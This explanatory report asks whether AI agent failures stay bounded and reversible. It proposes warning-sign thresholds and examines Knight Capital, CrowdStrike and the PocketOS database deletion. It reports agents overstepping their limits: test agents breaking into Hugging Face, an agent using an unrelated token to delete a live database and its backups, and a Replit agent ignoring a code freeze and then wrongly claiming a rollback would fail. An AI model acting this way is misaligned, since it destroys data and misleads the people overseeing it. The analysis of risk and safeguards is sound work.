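# Warning signs that AI agent failures are becoming unbounded or irreversible

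## What it means for an agent's failure to be bounded, and what would show otherwise

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal and takes some actions without a person's approval, whereas a chatbot produces text and waits. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes an agent as starting from a user's broad goal, turning it into a plan and carrying out the plan across websites, files and other programs. Agents moved into daily use during 2026. They delete files, change live computer systems and spend money, often with nobody watching the individual steps.

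*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the policy institute RAND, recounts cases of agents wiping company codebases and leaking sensitive information. So far the losses have mostly been small. Optimists expect them to stay small, while critics expect them to grow, become permanent, or fall on people who had no part in the decision to use an agent. Both camps can see the same accident as support for their view, so it helps to define a contained failure first, and to specify what event would show that failures are no longer contained.

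### What an agent can reach

In an AI agent, a language model receives a goal and a list of tools. It outputs a tool call, which is a short structured request to do something such as run a command or pay an invoice. An ordinary program wrapped around the model executes the call and feeds the result back, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The model can change things only through this program, which uses whatever rights it holds on other systems.

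Those rights come from credentials such as passwords, keys and tokens. A database that receives a valid token checks what the token permits (perhaps only reading, or access to one folder) and carries out any request within those limits. It cannot check whether the request is sensible. An approval step pauses certain calls until a person agrees.

Even a small task can require an agent to have broad access. In Open to Debate's *Should We Stop Trusting AI Agents with Our Information?*, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, describes an agent that books a birthday dinner. It needs the user's contacts, credit card and browser, and maybe the calendar. An agent with that access could do much more than book the dinner.

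Ball, in *Joy & Curiosity #105*, describes how the software company Amp lets its agent ship code to customers, read logs, send emails, grant credits and do everything else that an engineer there can do, except write to the database. That exception is a real boundary, but the agent may still be able to change the database indirectly, because the code it ships usually runs with the application's own credentials, and applications routinely write to databases. Assessing what an agent can damage therefore requires checking indirect routes as well as direct permissions.

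A *bounded failure* is one whose possible loss has an identifiable cap, such as a spending limit, a narrow permission or a working stop. An agent with a $200 prepaid card may make a foolish purchase, but it can't lose more than $200, however badly the model behaves. A stop button caps the loss only if someone presses it before the damage is done.

People often confuse safeguards that make accidents rarer with safeguards that limit how bad an accident can be. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) built a check that halts an agent when it lacks information, cannot verify the state of a system, or has no explicit approval for a high-impact step. Across 144 scenarios and seven families of models, the check blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions. That is useful, but roughly one hazardous action in ten still went through, and the worst of those could be as bad as it would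 have been with no check. They cite a failure from Microsoft's testing in which a user asks an agent to "get rid of" one record and the agent deletes the whole table. A better reading of the request would have prevented that, but only a credential that could not delete tables would have limited the damage however the agent read the request.

### Size, reversibility and spread

When people call a failure "contained", they can mean that it did little damage, that somebody repaired it, or that it affected only the people who chose to run the agent. A failure can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

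Suppose an agent at a mining company corrupts the database that schedules the trucks. The company stops digging for a week and loses $30 million, but it recovers every record from a backup, and nobody outside the company is harmed. Now suppose an agent tidying a laptop deletes the only copy of someone's wedding photographs. The loss affects one household and costs almost nothing, but no amount of money can bring the photographs back. Or suppose an agent restarts the wrong server at an online map service. Two million people lose their maps, but only for ten minutes.

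The third case has a rough precedent in the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a Cornell student released in 1988, meant to gauge the size of the internet. According to Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, it reached some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network, and slowed them until they were useless. Its maker could not call it back, but it did not erase files, and owners could clean their machines.

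An *irreversible failure* is one after which nobody can restore the earlier state at acceptable cost in the time that matters. What counts as acceptable cost or soon enough is unavoidably a matter of judgment. A lost database that clerks could retype from paper for $40 million is recoverable in principle but not in practice, so whether a failure is reversible always depends partly on its size. Timing matters too, because a hospital record restored on Thursday doesn't help a patient who needed it on Tuesday.

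Whether a failure is bounded usually depends on the *recovery window*, the time during which a clean copy of the data, or a right to reverse the transaction, still exists. A company that overwrites its backups every thirty days has thirty days to notice a failure. A card payment can be disputed for weeks, while a cryptocurrency transfer typically can't be reversed at all. An agent can also close the window itself, as happened at the software firm PocketOS, where a deletion also erased the backups. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that an agent that fills a gap with a guess normally leaves no record of having guessed. The window may therefore be closing before anyone knows there is something to recover.

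### The optimist claim

To call agents' failures bounded is to claim that they are small, that people repair them, and that institutions adapt after each one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed this claim most fully, beginning with *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their view allows for accidents, since they compare AI to electricity, which has killed many people.

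They argue that organisations require a system to perform reliably on lesser decisions before trusting it with consequential ones, so a system that misreads its instructions will fail the earlier trials. Companies also have a financial reason to control their agents, since a badly controlled agent makes too many mistakes to be worth running. In their example of self-driving cars, Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Where market incentives fall short, regulation follows. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, new curbs such as circuit breakers came in. In the terms used above, circuit breakers bound a failure by halting trading when prices move too fast.

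They therefore recommend resilience, which Marchant and Stevens define as a system's capacity to absorb a shock and keep doing its job. A government can pursue resilience without predicting which accident will happen. It funds early warning, requires companies to report failures, strengthens defences and avoids dependence on a single provider, so that any accident does less damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a September 2025 restatement in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it, so the system cannot remove them by becoming cleverer. For example, an agent with a $200 card can spend only $200 on it, even if the underlying model improves. This seems right for caps that another institution enforces, but much less certain for permissions that an agent could get around by finding a second credential.

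That was tested in the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In their newest statement on agents, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the episode supports what they call the continuity hypothesis. Rogue behaviour became visible while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely even though the harm was fairly small. They also acknowledge that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, and had underestimated how fast abilities could grow in areas like hacking. They now describe themselves as "cautiously optimistic" that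 methods of control can keep pace, provided companies and governments fund them.

That proviso changes the claim substantially, because in 2026 somebody has to build the limits that in 2025 looked like a by-product of how firms behave anyway. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) concedes that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

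Others hold looser versions of this view. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, Whittaker's opponent in the debate, said that people will learn to improve agents by using them. Silicon Prairies would even welcome incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, because institutions used the Morris worm to prepare for deliberate attacks. Jackson agrees that accidents that do little damage can be a sign of learning, but cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways with little slack between them, however good the safety devices. Agents add speed and unpredictability to such systems. Jackson thinks each event could plausibly cause millions to billions of dollars in damage, below the level of a national catastrophe, though enough such events could cancel out the gains from using AI.

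The critics have different concerns. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risk to people rises with the control a user gives up, which makes the spread of agents itself the problem. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes, among other things, that outside controls are enough if the system's own aims are wrong. Lorin Hochstein's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) makes a forecast about a near-term proposal that agents should respond first when live systems break, with a human joining only if the agent cannot fix the fault.

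Narayanan and Kapoor, who are less inclined than most to expect unbounded failures, allow for some exceptions. One is a firm so large that its accident would affect almost everyone. They write that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophically widespread data loss. They treat this mainly as a reason to prevent such concentration, but it also describes what an unbounded failure would look like.

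### What would count as evidence

A *falsifying indicator* is an observable event, chosen in advance, that is much more likely if the optimist claim is false than if it is true. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is.

Suppose an onlooker thinks the optimist claim has an 80% chance of being right, which is odds of 4 to 1. The indicator is a $100 million loss caused by an agent within two years, which would have a 5% chance of happening if the optimists are right and a 40% chance if they are wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. If the loss happens, the odds go from 4 to 1 to 4 to 8, and the onlooker's confidence drops from 80% to 33%.

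A weaker indicator is an agent somewhere deleting a company's database. That is nearly certain to happen either way, with a probability of, say, 95% if the optimists are right and 99% if they are wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, so confidence that the optimists are right falls from 80% to about 79%. The story may be horrible to read, but it is almost no evidence on this question, because no optimist said it wouldn't happen.

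An indicator is stronger evidence if it is fixed in advance. Imagine twenty different alarming events, all independent, each with a 5% chance if the optimists are right and a 40% chance if they are wrong. A critic who waits to see which one occurs, and then calls it the telling one, is really using the indicator "at least one of twenty". Its probability is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, if the optimists are right, and practically 100% if they are wrong. That makes it only about 1.6 times as likely if they are wrong, compared with 8 times for a single event chosen in advance. Optimists can cheat in the opposite direction by deciding after each loss that it was still a small one.

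Two years without the $100 million loss would also be evidence, though weaker, and would raise the onlooker's confidence that failures are bounded from 80% to about 86%. Even that increase assumes the 40% estimate was reasonable. If losses are heavy-tailed, so that a few huge events make up much of the total, the chance of seeing one in any two years could be low even in a dangerous world, and its absence would be even weaker evidence.

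Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 5% and the 40%, which are indeed invented. They argue in their 2025 essay that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no proper grounding, because there is neither a set of similar past events to count nor a precise model to calculate from. But the test also works with much rougher judgements, as long as people say before the event which outcomes would surprise them and roughly how much. Narayanan and Kapoor have joined several efforts to agree on indicators with their opponents, and they say that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

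Without such an agreement, the two sides drew different conclusions from the Hugging Face break-in. Many AI safety researchers took it as a sign of much worse to come, while Narayanan and Kapoor took it as confirmation that problems become visible early. If both theories made the break-in about equally likely, it isn't evidence for one over the other.

### Four warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) offers a model for setting thresholds in advance, with five warning levels. Level 1 covers behaviour that appears only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 begins with isolated incidents in real use. These levels are based on where a behaviour appears, but testing the optimist claim that failures stay bounded would require levels based on damage.

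| Warning sign | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Major loss under spending or infrastructure authority | A single incident costs at least $100 million; an agent took the decisive step without a person's approval of it; a company filing, court, regulator or insurer confirms the sum |
| Damage that outlasts backups | Thirty days after an agent destroyed or moved them, data or funds belonging to at least 1,000 people or firms are still missing, and the recovery window has closed |
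| A run of several days with spreading damage | Agents act for more than 72 hours before anyone stops them; at least ten organisations that never used them suffer an outage or lose data or money, some of them after the first day |
| Insurers repricing or refusing | At least three large commercial insurers raise prices by a quarter or more, or withdraw cover, for firms that run agents, and give claims they have paid as the reason |

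*Spending authority* here means permission to move money, trade or buy without approval for each transaction. *Infrastructure authority* means permission to change or delete live systems that other people depend on. An agent with neither is unlikely to cause a $100 million loss, so the first sign concerns whether firms have given agents these powers faster than they have capped them.

The exact figures are matters of judgement, and someone who prefers $50 million or two weeks should say so now, but the reasons behind them are less arbitrary. The thirty-day wait is there because a supplier sometimes finds a forgotten copy of data that seemed lost. The threshold of 1,000 owners excludes the wedding photographs, because any optimist would expect a permanent loss of that size now and then. Seventy-two hours covers a long weekend, and a company whose agents can harm strangers for longer than that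 has no working way to stop them.

The condition on insurers is the strictest, because insurers also refuse risks that they merely don't understand. A cautious underwriter is likely to exclude agent failures before the first claim, even if losses are small. A price rise after a run of claims is better evidence of large losses, because it would be much less likely if losses were small.

The signs also overlap. A single disaster could easily trigger three of them, and multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they came from separate events would badly overstate the case. The thresholds also date from December 2026, after that summer's break-ins, so they can test 2027 properly but 2026 only roughly.

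### The legal thresholds

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models, also sets thresholds, though for a different purpose. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The dollar figure is ten times the first threshold in the table. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, committed a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An agent that mistakenly deleted $2 billion worth of a client's records using its own valid credentials would arguably meet none of these conditions, even though the accident would be highly informative about whether agent failures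 are bounded.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to the vocabulary of this debate. Its definition of a serious incident includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, alongside death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. On a plain reading, an infrastructure disruption must be both serious and irreversible, so a regional power cut that lasts four days and ends with every system restored would have to qualify under one of the other headings. The Act also sets no monetary threshold, so two observers could disagree about whether an incident qualifies. According to an opinion piece on AIhub, a proposal called the Digital Omnibus has pushed meaningful enforcement back to 2027–2028.

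The larger difficulty for outside observers is that the event may not be reported at all. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* analyzes the Hugging Face case and finds that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events and that the European duty to report also has key limitations. It cites two more incidents that illustrate the risk of underreporting, one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Public databases do not fill the gap because, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025, the AI Incident Database draws on news stories and so misses whatever the news leaves out. A company that loses $100 million in public markets will have to explain the loss, but a private firm that loses its customers' records may not, so the second warning sign could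 appear well before outsiders can see it.

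## Knight Capital and CrowdStrike: large automated losses before AI agents

Automated systems were causing losses of hundreds of millions of dollars long before people gave language models access to their accounts. Two cases are unusually well documented: the brokerage Knight Capital's trading loss of 1 August 2012 and the security company CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024. Neither involved an AI agent, so they give a baseline for judging the first very large loss an agent causes.

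### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, received customers' orders, split each into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges without human approval. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock markets, reconstructed the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

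Knight was preparing SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors, due to open on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders for as long as it ran.

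From 27 July, a technician copied the new code onto the SMARS servers in stages but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled" between about 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

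When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but it couldn't pass this on to SMARS. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but no program stopped the orders when the account went over it, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit. Engineers looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

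SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. This left Knight holding $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and short another $3.15 billion. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about 7% of their combined size. The positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic halt tied to that $2 million limit would have stopped the trading almost immediately. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

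The exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, and only those at least 30% away from the opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). Knight wanted many more cancelled, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the campaign group Better Markets discussed in *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012). SEC chair Mary Schapiro saw no good reason to spread the cost of one firm's technology mistakes across the market, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. But Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012) that a blunder by a few employees shouldn't put a whole firm at risk. Schapiro's view prevailed, so nearly all of these trades had no recovery window.

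Within a week, investors put in $400 million in exchange for preferred shares convertible into about 73% of the company. Knight Capital (2012) told its stockholders that without the money, the crisis would have threatened its ability to keep operating.

Knight is mixed evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that regulation catches up with automation. The exchange said its circuit breakers worked normally that morning, but they respond to a stock's price, and Knight's problem was the size of its own position. A separate SEC rule, which had applied to Knight since July 2011, did cover that problem by requiring brokers to have controls that block orders beyond a preset amount of capital. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight later paid $12 million to settle charges in what the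 SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### CrowdStrike's update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, and loads early in startup so that it is in place before any malicious program. A fault in the kernel can crash the whole machine, whereas a fault in a web browser usually closes only the browser.

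CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released files describing new attack patterns separately. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) classes these files as configuration data, not code, and lists staggered release and more customer control over them as changes the company will make in response to the outage.

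The file that CrowdStrike released at 04:09 UTC on 19 July contained a rule that used 21 inputs, but the Falcon software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier files had the same mismatch, but their 21st entry was a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never had to look up the value. The new rule required it to, so Falcon read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. A checking program had passed the file because it also assumed 21 inputs, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Delta Air Lines argues in a lawsuit that a test on one computer would have caught the fault, and a Georgia judge has allowed it to try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).

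CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, or more than 100,000 a minute on average. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) attributes the scale of the disruption to CrowdStrike's use by organisations that run critical services.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but did little for the rest. A machine that had the bad file would typically start up, load Falcon and crash again before it could download a correction. The repair only required deleting the file, but somebody had to get the machine running long enough to do it. In the procedure described in Microsoft's *KB5042429*, a technician plugs in a USB stick, restarts the computer, presses a key to reach the startup menu and boots from the stick. If the disk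 was encrypted, the technician might also have to type in that machine's own recovery key. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported that some organisations couldn't get at their keys because of the outage itself. Administrators could also start machines over a local network, but this needed a server on the same part of the network, and often a visit to each machine to change its settings.

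Delta reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. By 29 July, CrowdStrike counted about 99% of its Windows installations back online, which is within the normal weekly variation. The data on the machines had mostly stayed intact, so the failure was reversible in the sense used here, although the cancelled flights and lost working days could not be undone.

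### What the $5.4 billion covers

The usual estimate of the damage from the CrowdStrike outage is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). Parametrix monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their outages. Its modeled estimate covers direct losses (lost revenue and added expenses) at the 500 largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. It omits smaller companies, companies outside the US, and knock-on losses at firms that depended on the ones that went down. Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10–20% of the total. Fortune (2024) reported two other estimates of the insured loss, $300 million to $1 billion from the broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the analysts CyberCube.

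Parametrix announced its estimate five days after the outage. Its *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) put the six large airlines' losses at about $860 million, an average of $143 million each. Later claims from two of the airlines allow a rough check. Delta says it lost $500 million. United Airlines puts its covered loss at $113.7 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Together, the two claims total $614 million. Both companies are in litigation and have reasons to count generously, but their figures suggest that Parametrix's airline estimate was of the right order of magnitude.

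Dollar estimates leave out some of the harm. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to detect failures in nearly 1,100 services at 759 US hospitals. More than half of those services were non-clinical or impossible to classify, and downtime measurements can't show whether any patient was worse off.

### Why the losses were so large

SMARS could commit Knight's capital, and CrowdStrike could change what ran in the kernel of its customers' computers, without anyone approving each action. The companies had good reasons for this, since a person can't approve thousands of trades a minute and defences against new attacks must arrive quickly. But the same speed meant that most of the damage was done before anyone understood the fault.

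The two companies' attempts to stop the damage fell short in different ways. Knight's staff could watch the loss grow, but nothing cut SMARS off automatically, and their attempt to return to an earlier version made the problem worse. CrowdStrike's reversal worked as intended and limited how many machines crashed, but each machine that had already crashed had to be repaired individually. An AI agent's stop button could easily have the same weakness, preventing further damage without repairing what the agent had already done.

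Only CrowdStrike's failure depended on many organisations sharing a supplier. CrowdStrike's customers included nearly 60% of the Fortune 500, according to Fortune. Knight's error moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, which changed what other traders paid, but only Knight lost enough to threaten its survival. Much of the money Knight lost also went to the traders on the other side of its trades, whereas a cancelled flight or a closed clinic is mostly a loss to everyone.

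### Would a large agent loss be different?

Both losses would have met the $100 million threshold in the table of warning signs if an agent had taken the decisive step. A similar loss caused by an agent would disprove the claim that agents' losses are always small. It would be much weaker evidence that agents are a new kind of danger, because ordinary software has already caused losses this large.

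Suppose that ordinary software and the people running it cause a $100 million accident once every two years on average, and that agents take over a fifth of the work and do it exactly as safely. The chance that an agent causes at least one such accident in the next two years is then about 18%. If agents took over all of the work, it would be 63%. The earlier example assumed that the chance of such a loss was 5% if the optimists are right and 40% if the critics are right. Ordinary accidents would happen in either case, and raising the chances to 18% and 50% to account for them lowers the likelihood ratio from 8 to just under 3. After such a loss, an onlooker who began 80% confident in the optimists would be 59% confident, not 33%. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but the direction of the correction is fairly certain.

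The details of an accident therefore matter more than the amount lost. One detail to look for is an action that nobody specified. Nobody at Knight wanted 4 million trades, but people had written every instruction that produced them, and investigators could trace the loss to a missing counter and a missed server. If an agent runs a faulty script that an engineer wrote, the failure is the same kind as Knight's. It would be different if an agent, told to reduce trading fees, moved a firm's orders to an account that happened to have no position limit. No one would have written that step, so reviewing the code beforehand could not have revealed it.

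Recurrence after a fix is another such detail, but it needs a strict definition because ordinary software accidents recur too. In October 2011 Knight mistakenly used test data to quote prices in a live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send out bad orders. Ten months later it lost about sixty times as much. This is some evidence against the idea that small accidents teach firms to avoid large ones. CrowdStrike says its fault can't happen again, which is plausible because Falcon now checks the number of inputs. But in November 2025 the web traffic company Cloudflare had a somewhat similar outage when an oversized configuration file spread through its network, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*.

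Agents would differ from these earlier systems if the same agent repeated the same harmful action after its operator had corrected and tested it. Engineers can run a repaired program on the file that crashed it and confirm that it no longer crashes. Giving a language model a new instruction or further training usually makes a mistake rarer but does not rule it out. Revoking the agent's credential is a firmer fix, so harm that recurred after that would be stronger evidence of a difference.

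The remaining sign is losses that rise faster than use. If agents' tasks double from 100 million to 200 million a year and losses go from $20 million to $40 million, the average loss per task stays at 20 cents. If losses go to $80 million, the average doubles to 40 cents. One Knight-sized accident could produce that jump by chance, so identifying a real rise takes several years of data or a count of many medium-sized losses. Even a real rise could be due to people giving agents more dangerous work.

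Critics can accept all of this and reply that the duller explanation is what worries them. Few firms had Knight's access to the exchanges, and those that did were subject to a rule written for that purpose. CrowdStrike puts each new Windows version of Falcon through Microsoft's certification tests. A dental practice that gives an agent the password to its bank account and patient records gives it comparable power relative to the size of the business, with no such rule or test. If 50 firms each have a 1-in-500 chance of a ruinous accident every year, there will be one about every ten years. With 50,000 firms there will be about a hundred a year, even if no agent is worse than SMARS.

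This reply seems right about how often serious losses would happen, but less convincing about their size. A dental practice doesn't have $460 million to lose, and the ruin of a hundred small firms a year would be terrible for their owners but not an unbounded loss for the economy. The argument is much stronger if the 50,000 accidents aren't independent, which would be the case if all the firms used the same model.

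## PocketOS: a deletion that took the backups with it

PocketOS is a small company that sells software to other small companies, mostly car rental firms, which use it to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database and every recent backup the company knew of in about nine seconds. The data was back by Monday. The incident could support either an optimistic or a pessimistic view of agent failures, depending on why the data came back.

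### One request to Railway

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, which the web-hosting company ETC Maryland later reprinted. PocketOS was using an AI agent in Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system where mistakes are supposed to be harmless. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

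To do that, the agent needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway accepted it for almost anything. The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete, by its ID, the volume that held the live database. Railway checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume.

Someone who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. But deletion requests from programs took effect immediately, as Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and customers' automated scripts had come to rely on this immediate deletion.

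Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane says every token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's token page made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Both could be right, because the narrower tokens seem to limit where the holder can act but not what the holder can do there. PocketOS presumably needed its token to change domains on the live site, and a token limited to the live site could still have been used to delete the live volume. Crane wants tokens limited by type of action, and a token that only allowed domain changes could not have been used to delete the volume.

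The agent also had written rules, one of which prohibited destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover it, though its intent did. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced a list of the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The model wrote that list after the deletion, so it's poor evidence of the cause. It does suggest that the rules were in the model's context and didn't prevent the deletion.

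### What was lost and what came back

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. He restored the service from the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, staff at rental desks had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in the three months after the backup were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

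When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, his customers were already working again on old data, but Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. Some reports wrongly described those 30 hours as an outage. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), for example, lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss".

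The data loss that weekend was real but temporary. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), which describes the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab also says the customer has all its data back. Crane had contacted lawyers two days earlier and had no reason to flatter Railway, so his public relief is some evidence that the recovery was real. A count of irreversible incidents based on the early reports would wrongly include this one.

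Crane was right that he had no recent backup he could use, but the data still existed. Railway's documentation warned customers that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and after the deletion Crane could see none. Abdelwahab says the request had spread to the backups and made them look unavailable on the website. Railway also keeps what he calls disaster backups of every customer's data at another site, in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, whether or not the customer has set up backups. A reply in a later thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, attributes the PocketOS recovery to a snapshot that Railway held for such events.

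Recovering the database could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms. Any bookings they entered over the weekend went into the three-month-old copy, so somebody presumably had to merge those with the recovered database.

### How backups work

A snapshot records what a disk held at one moment. It's quick to make and good for undoing a bad edit. But if the snapshot is on the same disk, or the same credential can delete both, one request can remove the original and the copy. The other common protections avoid this by keeping the copy where that credential can't delete it, or by delaying the erasure after a request.

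| Protection | How it works | Would it have saved PocketOS's data? |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot tied to the disk | Records the disk's contents at one moment | No, because the customer loses access to it when the disk goes |
| Copy in a separate account | Another account or provider holds the data under its own credentials | Yes, up to the latest copy, unless the agent also found those credentials |
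| Copy that nobody can alter | The storage refuses all changes and deletions until a set date, even from the owner | Yes, up to the latest copy |
| Delayed deletion | The provider takes the disk out of use at once but erases it only after a waiting period | Yes, all of it, because Crane noticed within minutes |
| Point-in-time recovery | The provider restores an old backup and replays the log of later changes up to a chosen moment | Yes, nearly all of it, if the backup and the log were somewhere else |

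The last of these is the most precise. DBOS's *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy* describes a version in which the company starts a new database from a backup and rolls it forward to any time the customer names, such as the minute before the accident.

Delayed deletion would have been the simplest remedy for PocketOS, and Railway adopted it within days. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletion requests from programs, as it already did for deletions on its website, and it delays the deletion of backups too. But 48 hours can be too short for a firm that closes for the weekend. The agent deleted PocketOS's volume on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour wait would have ended on Sunday afternoon, before such a firm reopened.

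A separate account also protects against the provider's own mistakes. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion, and the fund's copies in other regions didn't help, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). The fund kept its data because it had a backup with another company. Railway runs on Google Cloud too, and on 20 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS rescue, Google Cloud blocked its account. The block took Railway offline for eight hours, according to ETC Maryland, and customers whose only copies were with Railway could do little but wait.

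The 48-hour delay also doesn't cover everything an agent can delete. It applies to the volume, but an agent with the database's password can empty the tables inside without deleting the volume itself. The forum thread about the PocketOS snapshot concerns a loss of this kind. A children's science education business in Canada had accidentally dropped a schema, which is a group of tables, from its live database and asked Railway for the same rescue PocketOS had received. The reply was that the two cases were very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume. In September 2026 another customer reported, in a thread titled *Volume data loss*, that the tables behind a live app with courses and members were empty. Railway's support bot answered that the volume was healthy and that Railway had no automatic snapshots or point-in-time recovery to restore the data.

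### Replit, Antigravity and OpenClaw

A similar deletion happened before the one at PocketOS. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs the code. The agent deleted the app's database of executive contacts even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. It then told him that rolling back to an earlier saved state would not work.

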